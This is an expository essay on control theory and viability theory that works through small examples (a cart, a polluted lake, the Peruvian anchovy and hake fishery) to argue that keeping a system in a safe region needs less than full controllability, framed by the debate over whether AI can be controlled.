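# Keeping a system in a safe region without full controllability: viability, invariance and the claim that AI cannot be controlled

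## Controllability and safety are different properties

Control theorists study how to influence systems that change over time, such as aircraft, chemical reactors and power grids, so that they behave acceptably. They distinguish two abilities that people usually call "control": bringing a system into any condition at will, and keeping it out of certain conditions, whatever else it does.

This distinction is central to a dispute about whether advanced AI can be made safe. Some authors infer from limits on control that it cannot be made fully safe. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) includes uncontrollability results from control theory in its evidence, and Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that "complete control" is unattainable. The reply is that a system is safe if it stays within an acceptable region, which does not require complete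 control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a delivery company whose driver decides how to drive the truck and unload the packages. The paper concludes that being in control cannot mean actively controlling every component at all times. Haider's definition of complete control combines full predictability with total adherence to safety requirements. A proof that nobody can have both would leave open whether somebody can have the second alone. Whether a system can be kept safe without full controllability is partly a mathematical question, and the mathematics is simple enough to do by hand in two dimensions.

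### States, inputs and regions

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the engineer and mathematician Rudolf Kalman. A system's *state* is the list of quantities that, together with whatever acts on the system from now on, determines how it evolves. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, described it as the least information about the past needed to predict its effect on the future. For a set of moving particles, the state is their positions and momenta, regardless of how they got there.

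An *input* is a quantity the controller can choose at each moment, usually within limits. Kalman's examples in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960) include a car's accelerator and steering wheel, and the material or heat fed to a chemical reactor. A *disturbance*, such as a gust of wind, is an influence the controller does not choose. The systems in this section have no disturbances. The starting state and the schedule of inputs together determine the state's path through time, called its *trajectory*.

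The *safe set* is the region of states that somebody has judged acceptable before the mathematical analysis begins, and everything outside it is the failure set. In *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, Clark (2022) gives the examples of a vehicle that keeps its distance from people and a temperature that stays within tolerated limits.

A set is *forward invariant* if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set when the set is forward invariant. The idea comes from computer science, where Leslie Lamport introduced a notion of safety in 1977 for reasoning about whether programs are correct. A safety property means that bad things do not happen, and a liveness property means that good things eventually do. Never leaving a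 region is therefore a safety property, while settling at a desired resting point is a liveness property. Ames and colleagues think control theorists have given safety far less attention than liveness.

Most systems need some control to stay in a safe region. A room in winter drops below 18 degrees if the heating is off, so the range from 18 to 22 degrees is not forward invariant for the unheated room. A strong enough heater with a thermostat makes it forward invariant. A set is *controlled invariant* if some choice of admissible inputs makes it forward invariant. Clark also distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of this property. In the weaker form, every point on the boundary has some input that stops the state from crossing there. In the stronger form, a single continuous rule supplies a suitable input at every point, and a machine can carry out such a rule.

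### Kalman's definition and the rank test

*Controllability* is the property that inputs can drive the system from any state to any other in finite time. Nguyen (2025), in *A short introduction to the control theory in finite-dimensional spaces*, gives the modern version for a linear system

x' = Ax + Bu,

where x is a list of n numbers (the state), u is the list of inputs, x' is the rate of change of x, and A and B are fixed matrices. Such a system is controllable over a time interval if, for every starting state and every target state, some input takes the one to the other by the end of the interval.

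Kalman's original 1960 definition was narrower. He called a state controllable if some input brings it to zero in finite time. In his survey *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), he distinguished this from reachability, the ability to get from zero to a given state, and insisted that the two concepts are entirely different. For example, in a discrete-time system whose next state is always zero, every state is controllable in the 1960 sense without any input, but only zero is reachable. For continuous-time linear systems with constant A and B, the two notions coincide, and together they give Nguyen's version, because the system can go from any state to zero and then from zero to the target.

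The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state directly. The columns of AB are the directions in which the system's own motion then carries that push, and those of A²B are the directions one stage later. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of A, so further terms add no new directions.

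What if the rank falls short? Kalman's 1968 lectures show that in suitable coordinates the state then splits into two groups of variables, p and q, with

p' = A₁₁p + A₁₂q + B₁u
q' = A₂₂q.

The equation for q contains neither u nor p, so the controller cannot affect q. Kalman had already defined a system as completely controllable in 1963 if no change of coordinates isolates a group of variables that the controller cannot affect. Safety depends almost entirely on how q behaves on its own, which the rank doesn't measure.

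Writers on AI often use "controllability" in a different sense. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (2026) uses it to mean that people can halt, constrain or redirect an AI system when necessary. This is closer to having an input in reserve that keeps the state in the safe set than to Kalman's property, since people who want an off switch aren't asking to be able to put the system into every possible state. From here on, "controllable" always has Kalman's meaning.

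### Three small systems and one box

Take a state of two numbers and let the safe set be the square box in which both lie between −1 and 1.

**A variable that decays.** Let

x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = u.

Here B = (0, 1) and AB = (0, 0), so the rank is 1 and the system is uncontrollable. The input has no influence on x₁, which shrinks as x₁(0)e⁻ᵗ, so no input can move x₁ from 0 to ½, or from ½ to exactly 0 in finite time. But if u = 0 at all times, x₁ moves towards zero and x₂ stays constant, so a state that starts anywhere in the box never leaves it. The controller can do this without measuring the state.

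Kalman gave a physical example of the same kind in 1963. His electrical network has one voltage source, an inductor and a capacitor, matched so that the network behaves like a plain resistance. The source drives the sum of the magnetic flux and the electric charge (in suitable units) but has no effect on their difference, so the circuit is uncontrollable in the full technical sense. This is not alarming, because with constant components the difference dies away, as x₁ does here.

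**A cart.** Let x be the position of a cart on a track, v its velocity, and u the push that a motor gives it:

x' = v, v' = u.

Now B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 0), so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. But at the corner of the box where x = 1 and v = 1, the cart is at the end of the permitted track and moving outwards. The motor can't change the velocity instantly, so the cart keeps going. If the motor can brake with strength at most M, the position after time t is at least 1 + t − Mt²/2, which exceeds 1 until t = 2/M. A motor ten times as strong shortens the excursion tenfold, but no motor of finite strength can prevent it.

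This doesn't contradict controllability, because Kalman's definition concerns only the start and end states. The rank test implies that some input can take the cart from the corner to rest at the centre in one unit of time, and u = 18t − 10 does so. On the way, the position rises to about 1.05 and the velocity then falls to about −1.78, so the state breaks both limits of the box before it reaches the centre.

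**A variable that grows.** Change one sign in the decaying system:

x₁' = +x₁, x₂' = u.

The rank is still 1, but x₁ now grows as x₁(0)eᵗ and no input affects it. The state leaves the box after about 4.6 units of time if x₁ starts at 0.01, and after about 13.8 if it starts at a millionth. The controller can keep the state inside only if x₁ starts at exactly 0. These starting points form a line segment with no width, which is useless in practice because the smallest error in x₁ puts the state off it.

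Neither property implies the other. The cart is controllable, but from some states in its box no input can prevent failure. The whole box is safe for the system with the decaying variable, even though that system is uncontrollable. The growing system has the same rank as the decaying one but does not stay safe. Anyone who argues that a system is unsafe because it is uncontrollable must therefore also show that the uncontrolled part drifts out of the safe set.

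An uncontrolled part can drift out of the safe region even if it eventually decays to zero. In the system x₁' = −x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂' = −x₂, which has no inputs, both variables decay to zero, but from the corner (1, 1) x₁ first climbs to about 4. An uncontrolled part can also stay in bounds and push a controlled variable out, through the term A₁₂q in Kalman's split. If x₁' = −x₁ and x₂' = 3x₁ + u, an unlimited input can cancel the push, but an input that never exceeds 1 in size cannot, because at the corner (1, 1) x₂ still rises at a rate of at least 2.

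The same example shows that the rank test assumes inputs can be arbitrarily large. Kalman noted in 1960 that with bounded inputs, a controllable system with unstable parts can return to zero only if those parts start within a bounded range. The simplest case is x' = x + u with u between −1 and 1, which passes the rank test. The controller can bring x back to zero from anywhere strictly between −1 and 1. If |x| > 1, the state diverges whatever the controller does. At x = 1, the controller can hold the state in place indefinitely with u = −1 but can never bring it back to zero.

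### In what sense staying is weaker

The claim that safety demands less than controllability is common, and on the evidence of the cart it can't be true without qualification. Set out in full, the two properties are these:

- The system is controllable if, for every starting state and every target state, there are an input and a time T at which the state is at the target.
- A set K is controlled invariant if, for every starting state in K, there is an input under which the state is in K at all times from then on.

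Safety requires much less than controllability in one respect. Controllability requires a path between every pair of states, while safety requires only one trajectory from each starting state that stays in the safe region, wherever in the region it goes. In the decaying system, applying zero input keeps the state in the box from every starting state there, even though most pairs of states in the box have no path between them.

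In another respect, controlled invariance requires more than controllability. The trajectory must satisfy its condition at every moment, forever, rather than only on arrival. The cart has a path from the corner to the centre, but it fails because that path runs through the failure set.

The two properties should be compared on the same region K. Suppose that inputs can take the state from any point of K to any other *without leaving K*. If K has more than one point, it is then controlled invariant, because the state can move back and forth between two points forever. The converse is false, since the decaying system can remain in its box but cannot travel from (0, 0) to (½, 0). Being able to stay in a region is therefore strictly weaker than being able to move freely within it. Kalman's controllability concerns movement through the whole space and doesn't require paths to stay in any region,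 so it implies nothing about a given region without a check of the paths.

### Stabilisability

Engineers mostly work with *stabilisability*, which lies between full controllability and the ability to stay within a region. A linear system is stabilisable if some feedback rule u = Kx, where the matrix K turns the current state x into an input u, makes the state approach the resting point from any starting state. The state need not reach that point in finite time, and the controller need not be able to steer it anywhere else.

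Controllability implies stabilisability. The strongest form of this result, which Kalman listed among the main theorems of the subject in his 1968 lectures, concerns the eigenvalues of the system with feedback. These numbers determine how fast each of the system's independent motions grows or decays. A system is controllable if and only if, for any set of n eigenvalues (with complex ones in matching pairs), some feedback rule produces that set. Feedback can therefore give a controllable system eigenvalues that all have negative real parts, which makes every motion die out. Kalman described the result as the "existence theorem" behind three decades of methods for building control systems.

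A stabilisable system need not be controllable. When the state is split into p and q, feedback can stabilise the part that the inputs reach, but the rest has to decay on its own. A criterion that Kalman credits to W. Hahn makes this easy to check. A system is uncontrollable exactly when some weighted combination z of the state variables receives no input and obeys z' = λz for a fixed number λ. An uncontrollable system is still stabilisable provided that every such λ has a negative real part. In both the decaying and the growing system z is x₁, but λ is −1 in the first and +1 in the second, so only the first is stabilisable.

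A stabilisable system always has some region around its resting point in which it can be kept safe, provided that the resting point lies in the interior of the safe set and the input limits leave some room on either side of zero. When a feedback rule u = Kx makes every motion die out, some quadratic function of the state decreases along every trajectory. The level sets of this function are nested ellipsoids around the resting point, and a trajectory that starts inside one of them stays inside it. A small enough ellipsoid fits within the safe set and also keeps the inputs within their limits, because Kx is small near the resting point. Stabilisability alone does not determine how large this safe region is.

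For the cart, one such set is the disc x² + v² ≤ 1, which lies inside the box and excludes the dangerous corner (1, 1). Under the rule u = −x − v, which acts as a spring and a brake, x² + v² changes at the rate 2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v². This rate is never positive, so a cart that starts in the disc stays in it.

Stabilisability is still neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a system in a particular region. The table adds two systems to the earlier three. In one, x₁ never changes, and in the other, each variable has its own input.

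| System | Controllable | Stabilisable | Starting points from which the state can stay in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁' = −x₁, x₂' = u | no | yes | all |
| x' = v, v' = u (the cart) | yes | yes | some; the corner (1, 1) is not among them |
| x₁' = x₁, x₂' = u | no | no | only those with x₁ = 0 |
| x₁' = 0, x₂' = u | no | no | all |
| x₁' = u₁, x₂' = u₂ | yes | yes | all |

People tend to forget the row with x₁' = 0. In that row, x₁ never changes and nobody can influence it, so it fails every test of control in the table but poses no danger.

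### Controlled invariant subspaces

For linear systems, the geometric approach gives an exact theory of the difference between staying in a region and moving about in it. Marro (2010) confirmed in a conference talk that two pairs of researchers had introduced the theory independently. He cited Basile and Marro's *Controlled and conditioned invariant subspaces in linear system theory* (1969) and a 1970 paper by W. M. Wonham and A. S. Morse on decoupling and pole assignment.

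The regions here are subspaces, meaning lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin. Keeping the state in a subspace means holding certain combinations of variables at exactly zero while everything else is free to vary. A subspace V is controlled invariant if, from every starting state in V, some input keeps the state in V for ever. The algebraic test for this is AV ⊂ V + Im B, where A describes the system's own motion and Im B is the set of directions in which inputs can push. V passes the test if an input can cancel any part of the system's own motion that would carry the state out of V.

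The test also gives a rule for staying in V. For each vector in a basis of V, we choose an input that cancels the outward part of the motion there. Because the system is linear, these choices extend to all of V as a feedback rule u = Fx. *Input Redundancy under Input and State Constraints* (2023) states that a subspace is controlled invariant if and only if such an F exists. Clark's two grades of controlled invariance are therefore equivalent for subspaces, since a continuous rule exists whenever staying is possible.

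In a *controllability subspace*, inputs can take the state from any point to any other along a path that stays in the subspace. *Distributed Unknown Input Observer Design with Relaxed Conditions* (2025), which applies this theory to platoons of vehicles, cautions that a controllability subspace differs from the *controllable subspace*, which contains every state that inputs can reach from zero by any route. The dimension of the controllable subspace is the rank in Kalman's test.

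Every controllability subspace is controlled invariant, because the paths that connect its points never leave it. The converse is false, even for the cart, which is fully controllable. The line v = 0 contains all the states in which the cart stands still. It is controlled invariant, because a parked cart stays parked when u = 0. Inputs can move the cart between any two points on the line, but v must be nonzero along the way, so the line is not a controllability subspace.

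Other lines behave similarly. On v = −x, the rule u = −v keeps the state on the line, and the cart glides towards the centre. Any other input would take the state off the line, so the cart has no choice of speed or direction while it stays there. Every line through the origin except the velocity axis is controlled invariant for the cart, but none is a controllability subspace. The only controllability subspaces are the whole plane and, trivially, the origin.

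In practice, the engineer usually starts with a constraint and wants to know from which states the system can keep satisfying it. *Data-driven Meets Geometric Control* (2022) singles out the largest controlled invariant subspace contained in a given constraint, usually written V\*. It exists because the sum of two controlled invariant subspaces is also controlled invariant: if inputs can cancel the outward motion for each, they can cancel it for sums of their members. The constraint also contains a largest controllability subspace, R\*, which always lies inside V\*. For the cart with the constraint v = 0, V\* is the entire line of parked states and R\* is only the origin. The controller can satisfy the constraint forever from any parked state, but it cannot move the cart while doing so.

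Real safe sets, like the box, have edges, unlike subspaces, but they also have a largest part in which the controller can keep the state. If two sets are each controlled invariant, so is their union, because a state in the union belongs to one of them and can stay there. The union of all the controlled invariant sets inside a safe set is therefore the largest one, called the *viability kernel*. For the decaying system it is the whole box. For the growing system it is a line segment, and for the cart it contains the unit disc but not the corner.

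## Viability theory and the largest region that can be held

The union that defines the viability kernel usually has infinitely many members, so it can't be computed by combining them one by one. Finding the kernel requires a way to test whether the state can stay in a given set, preferably without computing trajectories. Mitio Nagumo proved such a test in 1942 for systems without inputs. From the 1970s, Jean-Pierre Aubin and others used it as the basis of a theory for systems with inputs.

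### Nagumo's theorem

Trajectories of a system without inputs, x' = f(x), are continuous, so the state can leave a closed set K (one that includes its boundary) only by crossing the boundary. By Nagumo's theorem, K is forward invariant exactly when the velocity f(x) at each boundary point does not point out of K. Checking this condition doesn't require knowing the velocities in the interior or solving the differential equation.

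On a smooth boundary it is obvious which directions point outward, but corners need a definition. The theorem uses the *tangent cone*, which Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced independently in the 1930s. Aubin, in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, a set of lecture notes from 1999, defines the tangent cone T_K(x) as the set of directions z for which

lim inf (as h → 0⁺) of dist(x + hz, K) / h = 0.

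In words, a direction z belongs to T_K(x) if arbitrarily short steps from x in that direction end in K or miss it by a distance that is negligible compared with the step. At an interior point, every direction qualifies. On the right edge of the cart's box, where x = 1, a direction qualifies if its first component is not positive. At the corner (1, 1), neither component may be positive. Nagumo's condition is that f(x) belongs to T_K(x) for every x in K.

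Engineers usually describe a safe set by inequalities b₁(x) ≥ 0, …, b_m(x) ≥ 0, and Clark gives the cone in that form. A direction z belongs to the cone if ∇bᵢ(x)·z ≥ 0 for every i with bᵢ(x) = 0, so that no function that has reached zero is about to decrease. The functions must satisfy a mild condition, which for a single function b means that its gradient must not vanish on the boundary. For example, x³ ≥ 0 describes the half-line x ≥ 0, but the gradient of x³ is zero at x = 0, so the formula accepts every direction there, including a velocity of −1, which takes the state out of the set.

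The tangent condition is necessary. If a trajectory from x stays in K, its position after a short time h is in K and differs from x + hf(x) by much less than h, so f(x) is in the cone. To prove that the condition is also sufficient, Aubin adapts Euler's method, which approximates a solution of a differential equation in small straight steps. After each step he moves the state to the nearest point of K. The tangent condition makes these corrections small compared with the steps, and as the steps shrink, some sequence of the corrected paths converges to a solution that stays in K.

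This argument needs f to be continuous, and it yields at least one solution that stays in K for a while. The solution lasts for ever if K is bounded or if f grows no faster than linearly, since the state then cannot reach infinity in finite time. Forward invariance requires every solution to stay in K, which follows if each starting state has only one solution. Solutions are unique if f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point, f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x. The equation x' = √|x| breaks this condition at 0. A state that starts there can stay for ever or follow x = t²/4. The set x ≤ 0 passes Nagumo's test, but the second solution leaves it.

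According to Aubin, mathematicians apparently forgot the theorem and rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years. Jean-Michel Bony in 1969 and Haïm Brezis in 1970 published versions that textbooks still cite. Bony's condition uses outward normals instead of tangents. It requires that the velocity have no positive component along any vector that points perpendicularly out of K. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) notes that the tangent cones of Bouligand, Bony and Francis Clarke coincide for convex sets but can differ for nonconvex sets.

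Nagumo's condition allows velocities that run exactly along the boundary. A state that circles the origin at distance 1 never leaves the unit disc, but the slightest outward error would push it out. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a strict version that uses a smaller cone and rules out these cases. A set meets the strict condition exactly when the state stays inside even if the velocity is slightly wrong.

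### Systems with a choice of velocity

A system with inputs can have several possible velocities at each state. If U(x) is the set of admissible inputs at x, these velocities form the set F(x) = {f(x, u) : u in U(x)}. The differential equation becomes a *differential inclusion*, x' ∈ F(x), which requires only that the velocity at each moment belong to F(x). For a cart whose motor can push with strength at most a, F(x, v) consists of all pairs (v, u) with u between −a and a.

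Differential inclusions are older than modern control theory. Aubin and Lesne, in *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes*, trace them to work by Marchaud and Zaremba in the early 1930s. Aubin came to them from economics and biology. In 1976 he set out to translate the title of biologist Jacques Monod's 1970 book, *Chance and Necessity*, into mathematics. The inclusion represents chance, because the state does not determine which velocity occurs, and the requirement to stay in K represents necessity.

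Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, contrasted this approach with optimal control, which selects the trajectory that scores best on some criterion. Optimal control assumes a decision-maker who knows the future well enough to evaluate trajectories and who chooses one at the outset. Aubin and Cellina thought that large social and biological systems meet none of these conditions. In their view, such systems have to survive, but they have no target and do not optimise anything.

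The central result is the *viability theorem*. K is *viable* if, from each starting state in K, at least one trajectory stays in K for ever. In the version that Aubin and Cellina give, K is closed and F satisfies these conditions:

- F is bounded, and each F(x) is non-empty and compact.
- Each F(x) is convex, so any mixture of two available velocities is also available.
- F is upper semicontinuous, which means that states close to x offer no velocities far from those available at x.

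K is then viable if and only if F(x) and T_K(x) share at least one velocity for every x in K. In other words, at each boundary point some admissible input must keep the state from heading outward. Aubin and Lesne use slightly different hypotheses, under which F may be unbounded if it grows at most linearly.

The theorem fails without convexity and semicontinuity. Suppose a thermostat cools a room at rate 1 when the temperature is at or above the set point and heats it at rate 1 when it is below. If the room starts at the set point, the equation has no solution. The temperature can't stay there, because the rate is −1, and it can't fall, because below the set point it rises. Yet the tangent condition holds trivially if every temperature is acceptable. Aubin and Cellina repair such cases by enlarging F at the discontinuity. Here they would allow all rates between −1 and 1 at the set point,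 so the temperature can stay there.

Real devices often lack the intermediate velocities that convexity requires. A motor, for example, may only be able to push at full force in one direction or the other. The relaxation theorem, which Aubin and Cellina credit to Filippov and Ważewski, says that if F is Lipschitz, rapid switching among the original velocities can follow any trajectory that uses mixtures of them, to within any chosen error over a finite period. Near the boundary of K, however, a small error can put the state outside K.

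A viable set is controlled invariant, in the weaker of the two senses that Clark distinguishes. Aubin reserves the word *invariant* for sets in which every trajectory that starts inside stays inside. When F is Lipschitz, the test for invariance is whether T_K(x) contains all of F(x), not just one member. The box of the decaying system is viable but not invariant, because a constant input u = 1 drives x₂ past the edge. Viability is enough when a controller picks the velocity, but invariance is needed when chance or an opponent picks it.

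### The kernel and its surroundings

Many safe sets fail the viability test somewhere. In the cart's box, every available velocity points outward on the right-hand side wherever v > 0, and on the left-hand side wherever v < 0. We delete those boundary points, then the states just inside that can't turn away from them in time, and then any others that can't avoid the deleted states. The viability kernel is what remains when nothing more needs deleting. Aubin proves that it is the largest closed subset of the safe set that passes the viability test.

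Aubin calls a set a *repeller* if its kernel is empty, so that every trajectory leaves it in finite time. The part of a safe set outside its kernel is always a repeller. A state there meets every constraint and may continue to do so for some time, but no inputs can keep it in the safe set for ever. It also cannot reach the kernel without first leaving the safe set, because a state that could do so would have a way to stay safe and would therefore already be in the kernel.

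The *exit function* τ(x) is the longest time that any choice of inputs can keep a state starting at x in the safe set. It is infinite in the kernel and finite everywhere else. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) gives the example of the system x' = x + u, with u between −1 and 1 and the safe set x ≤ 2. The kernel is x ≤ 1, because any state above 1 grows without bound whatever the input. Between 1 and 2, the best input is u = −1, which makes x − 1 grow as eᵗ, so τ(x) = −ln(x − 1).

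From x = 1.5, the system can stay safe for at most 0.7 units of time, but this maximum grows without limit as the starting point approaches 1. Staying safe for any length of time doesn't prove that the system started in the kernel, because some starting points outside the kernel allow it to stay safe even longer.

The *regulation map* lists, for each state x in the kernel V, the inputs that preserve viability:

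R(x) = {u in U(x) : f(x, u) belongs to T_V(x)}.

R(x) contains every admissible input when x is in the interior of the kernel, but may contain only one when x is on the boundary. A controller that always picks its input from R(x) keeps the state in the kernel. When R(x) contains more than one input, the controller can choose among them to serve other purposes, such as saving fuel.

Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, suggested that regulators in nature and society are lazy in this way, keeping the input they inherited as long as the state is in the interior. If the state reaches the boundary and the current input pushes it outward, a crisis begins. The regulator must then find a different input or enlarge the set of acceptable states, and if it can do neither, the system dies. Aubin also observed that regulation is more robust where R(x) contains more inputs.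 This is a reason not to wait until the state reaches the boundary, where there may be only one input that works and no room for a mistake.

### A cart that has to brake

The kernel can be worked out exactly for the cart, whose equations are x' = v and v' = u. Suppose the motor's push u lies between −a and a, and the safe set is again the box where x and v both lie between −1 and 1.

Suppose the cart is at x and moves right with speed v. Full braking stops it after time v/a, during which it travels v²/(2a). It can therefore stop on the track if

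x + v²/(2a) ≤ 1.

Braking only lowers its speed, so it doesn't exceed the speed limit, and once at rest it can stay there with u = 0. Every state with v ≥ 0 that satisfies this inequality is in the kernel.

No input can keep the cart on the track from the other states. Let s = x + v²/(2a), the point at which full braking would stop the cart. Then s' = v + vu/a = v(1 + u/a), which is never negative while the cart moves right. If s starts above 1, it therefore stays above 1 until the cart stops, and the cart stops at x = s, past the end of the track. The cart also can't stay on the track by moving right ever more slowly, because while x ≤ 1 its speed is at least √(2a(s₀ − 1)), where s₀ is the initial value of s, so it reaches the end in finite time. The case v ≤ 0 is the mirror image, with the condition x − v²/(2a) ≥ −1.

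The kernel is thus the box with two opposite corners cut away along parabolas. At speed v, the safe positions cover a length of 2 − v²/(2a). Integrating this length over all speeds gives the fraction of the box that the kernel fills, which is 1 − 1/(12a) if a ≥ ¼. For smaller a, the fastest carts cannot stop in time even when starting from the far end of the track, and the fraction is (4/3)√a.

| Maximum push a | Share of the box in the kernel | Highest permitted speed from which a cart at the centre can stop on the track |
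|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1 |
| 1 | 92% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 13% | 0.14 |

Kalman's rank test gives a rank of 2 for all six carts. The differences come entirely from *control authority*, meaning how strongly the inputs can affect the state.

With a = 0.1, more than half of the acceptable states lead to a violation whatever the controller does. For example, a cart at the centre of the track moving at half the speed limit needs a distance of 1.25 to stop but has only 1. Full braking delays its exit from time 2 to about 2.8, and it still passes the end at a speed of about 0.22. Anybody who monitors only the two constraints would see nothing wrong until the cart leaves the track. An alarm has to go off at the edge of the kernel, while the controller can still prevent the exit.

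The exit function also behaves differently from the one in Agrawal and Panagou's example. Just outside the curved part of the kernel's boundary, the time left before exit is close to v/a, and on the boundary it jumps to infinity. With a = 0.1, any cart that starts outside the kernel leaves the box within about 6.3 units of time. A cart still in the box after 7 units must have started in the kernel, so for this system a finite safe record can prove something about the starting state.

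In the interior of the kernel, any push from the motor is allowed. On the top edge, where v = 1, the motor must not accelerate the cart. On the curved edge, it must brake fully, because s must not grow and s' is zero only when u = −a. At the point (1, 0), where the cart stands still at the end of the track, even an outward push passes the tangent test, because x is momentarily not changing. But if the motor keeps up that push for any length of time, the cart leaves the kernel.

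Agrawal and Panagou also treat a more realistic braking problem, in which a car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap in metres must be at least 1.8 times the following car's speed in metres per second, and that car can brake at no more than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Ignoring air and rolling resistance, full braking reduces the required gap by about 4.4 metres each second (1.8 × 2.45). If the car is at the minimum gap and closing faster than 4.4 metres per second (about 16 kilometres per hour), it will break the rule whatever its controller does. A controller therefore cannot enforce the rule from every state that satisfies it. Agrawal and Panagou construct a smaller set of these states within which the controller can keep the car.

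### A polluted lake

Researchers have computed kernels for ecosystems, where people have few levers and little hope of steering the system to a state of their choice. Phosphorus from farms, for example, can turn a clear lake eutrophic, which harms its wildlife and puts off tourists. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, use a model with two state variables, the phosphorus input L and the concentration P in the water:

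L' = u
P' = −bP + L + rP^q/(m^q + P^q).

Farmers and local authorities choose only u, the rate at which the phosphorus input changes, and only within limits. The term bP is the phosphorus that the lake loses through outflow and sedimentation. The last term is the phosphorus recycled within the lake, which rises steeply as P approaches m.

The worked case uses b = 0.7, r = m = 1 and q = 8. The safe set requires L to be at least 0.1 micrograms per litre, so that farming can continue, and P to be at most 1.4 micrograms per litre, so that the lake stays clear. Part of the kernel's boundary is the line L = 0.1, up to the highest concentration on it at which the lake is in balance. The rest is the trajectory that reaches that balance point while the farms cut phosphorus as fast as the limits allow. This trajectory plays the same role as the braking parabola for the cart.

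With these parameter values, the balance point is P ≈ 1.09. Above it, recycling and the minimum input together exceed the losses, so the concentration rises past 1.4. All states with P between about 1.09 and 1.4 therefore satisfy both constraints at first, but the system cannot be kept within them.

Alvarez and colleagues list three remedies for a lake outside the kernel: relax the constraints, allow stronger controls or modify the lake itself. Stronger controls would rescue some lakes with a high input and a concentration below 1.09. Above that concentration, even an instant cut to the minimum input, L = 0.1, would not save the lake, so the committee would have to relax a constraint or change the lake. If the lake is inside the kernel, the committee can keep it acceptable for ever without aiming at any particular state. In one example trajectory, the farms alternately raise and lower the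 phosphorus input, and the lake repeats the same cycle indefinitely.

People have to choose the constraints before the calculation begins. *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries* points out that data alone cannot justify this choice, because it involves value judgements. The calculation can show whether a set of demands is consistent. For the lake, it shows that the demands of farming and clear water conflict at some concentrations that both sides would accept.

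### Anchovy and hake

Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2009), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, studied the Peruvian fishery for anchovy and for hake, which eat anchovy. Each year managers choose how intensively to fish each species. They can remove fish but not add them, so they can't bring the stocks to arbitrary levels. The constraints are minimum stocks of 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake, and minimum annual catches of 2 million and 5,000 tonnes respectively.

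Time advances in whole years here, so the tangent cone plays no part, and a state is viable if some permitted catch leads to another viable state. The kernel turns out to have an explicit formula. With y for the anchovy stock and z for the hake stock, it contains the states in which both stocks are above their minimum and

z ≤ (1/α) [R(1 − y/κ) − (Y + y₀)/y].

Here y₀ is the minimum anchovy stock, Y is the minimum anchovy catch, α measures how heavily hake prey on anchovy, and R and κ describe how anchovy multiply. The constraints set no upper limit on hake, but the kernel does, because with too many hake the anchovy stock falls below its minimum the following year even if the boats take only the minimum catch. At 7 million tonnes of anchovy, the limit is about 600,000 tonnes of hake.

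The formula covers only one year, which is enough for this fishery. From any state that can survive one year, the managers can fish both stocks down to exactly their minimum levels. At those levels each stock can replace the minimum catch, so the managers can repeat the procedure every year.

Ocaña Anaya and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from data for 1971 to 1981, a period that includes the collapse of the anchovy stock. Of the eleven observed states, only the first lies in the kernel, and all the later ones are outside the safe set. In the model, the managers of 1971 could therefore have met all four constraints indefinitely while taking up to 5.4 million tonnes of anchovy and 56,800 tonnes of hake each year. These figures are not far from the yields of 5 million and 35,000 tonnes that the Peruvian authorities set for 2007.

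This is weaker evidence about the real fishery than about the model. The researchers fitted five parameters to eleven years of data, left out other predators of anchovy such as mackerel and seabirds, and picked a period with no strong El Niño after 1972. The formula is exact for the equations, but a stock safely inside the model's kernel may be outside the real one.

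## Computing the region and what it costs

The kernels of the cart and the Peruvian fishery have exact formulas, but those of most systems don't. For most systems, engineers compute the kernel with an algorithm that starts with the whole safe set, deletes every state from which no admissible input leads back into the set, and repeats this on what remains until a pass deletes nothing.

### Twenty-five states

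A coarse version of the cart is small enough to do by hand. Its position x is a whole number from 0 to 4, its velocity v is a whole number from −2 to 2, and the motor's push u is −1, 0 or 1. At each step,

next x = x + v, next v = v + u.

All 25 combinations of position and velocity are acceptable, and anything outside these ranges is a failure.

The push does not affect the next position, so the first pass deletes every state in which x + v falls outside the track. The cart runs off the right-hand end from (3, 2), (4, 2) and (4, 1), and off the left-hand end from their mirror images (1, −2), (0, −2) and (0, −1). Deleting these six states leaves 19.

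The state (2, 2) survives the first pass because the cart moves from there to position 4, which is on the track. But its velocity will then be 1 or 2, and the first pass deleted both (4, 1) and (4, 2). The second pass therefore deletes (2, 2) and its mirror image (2, −2), which leaves 17 states. The state (1, 2) remains because the cart can brake to (3, 1) and then to (4, 0), where it can stand still forever. On the third pass, each of the 17 states has a successor among the 17, so the algorithm stops. The table shows the pass on which the algorithm deletes each state.

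| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 2 | kept | kept | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| v = 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | 1 |
| v = 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| v = −1 | 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| v = −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | kept | kept |

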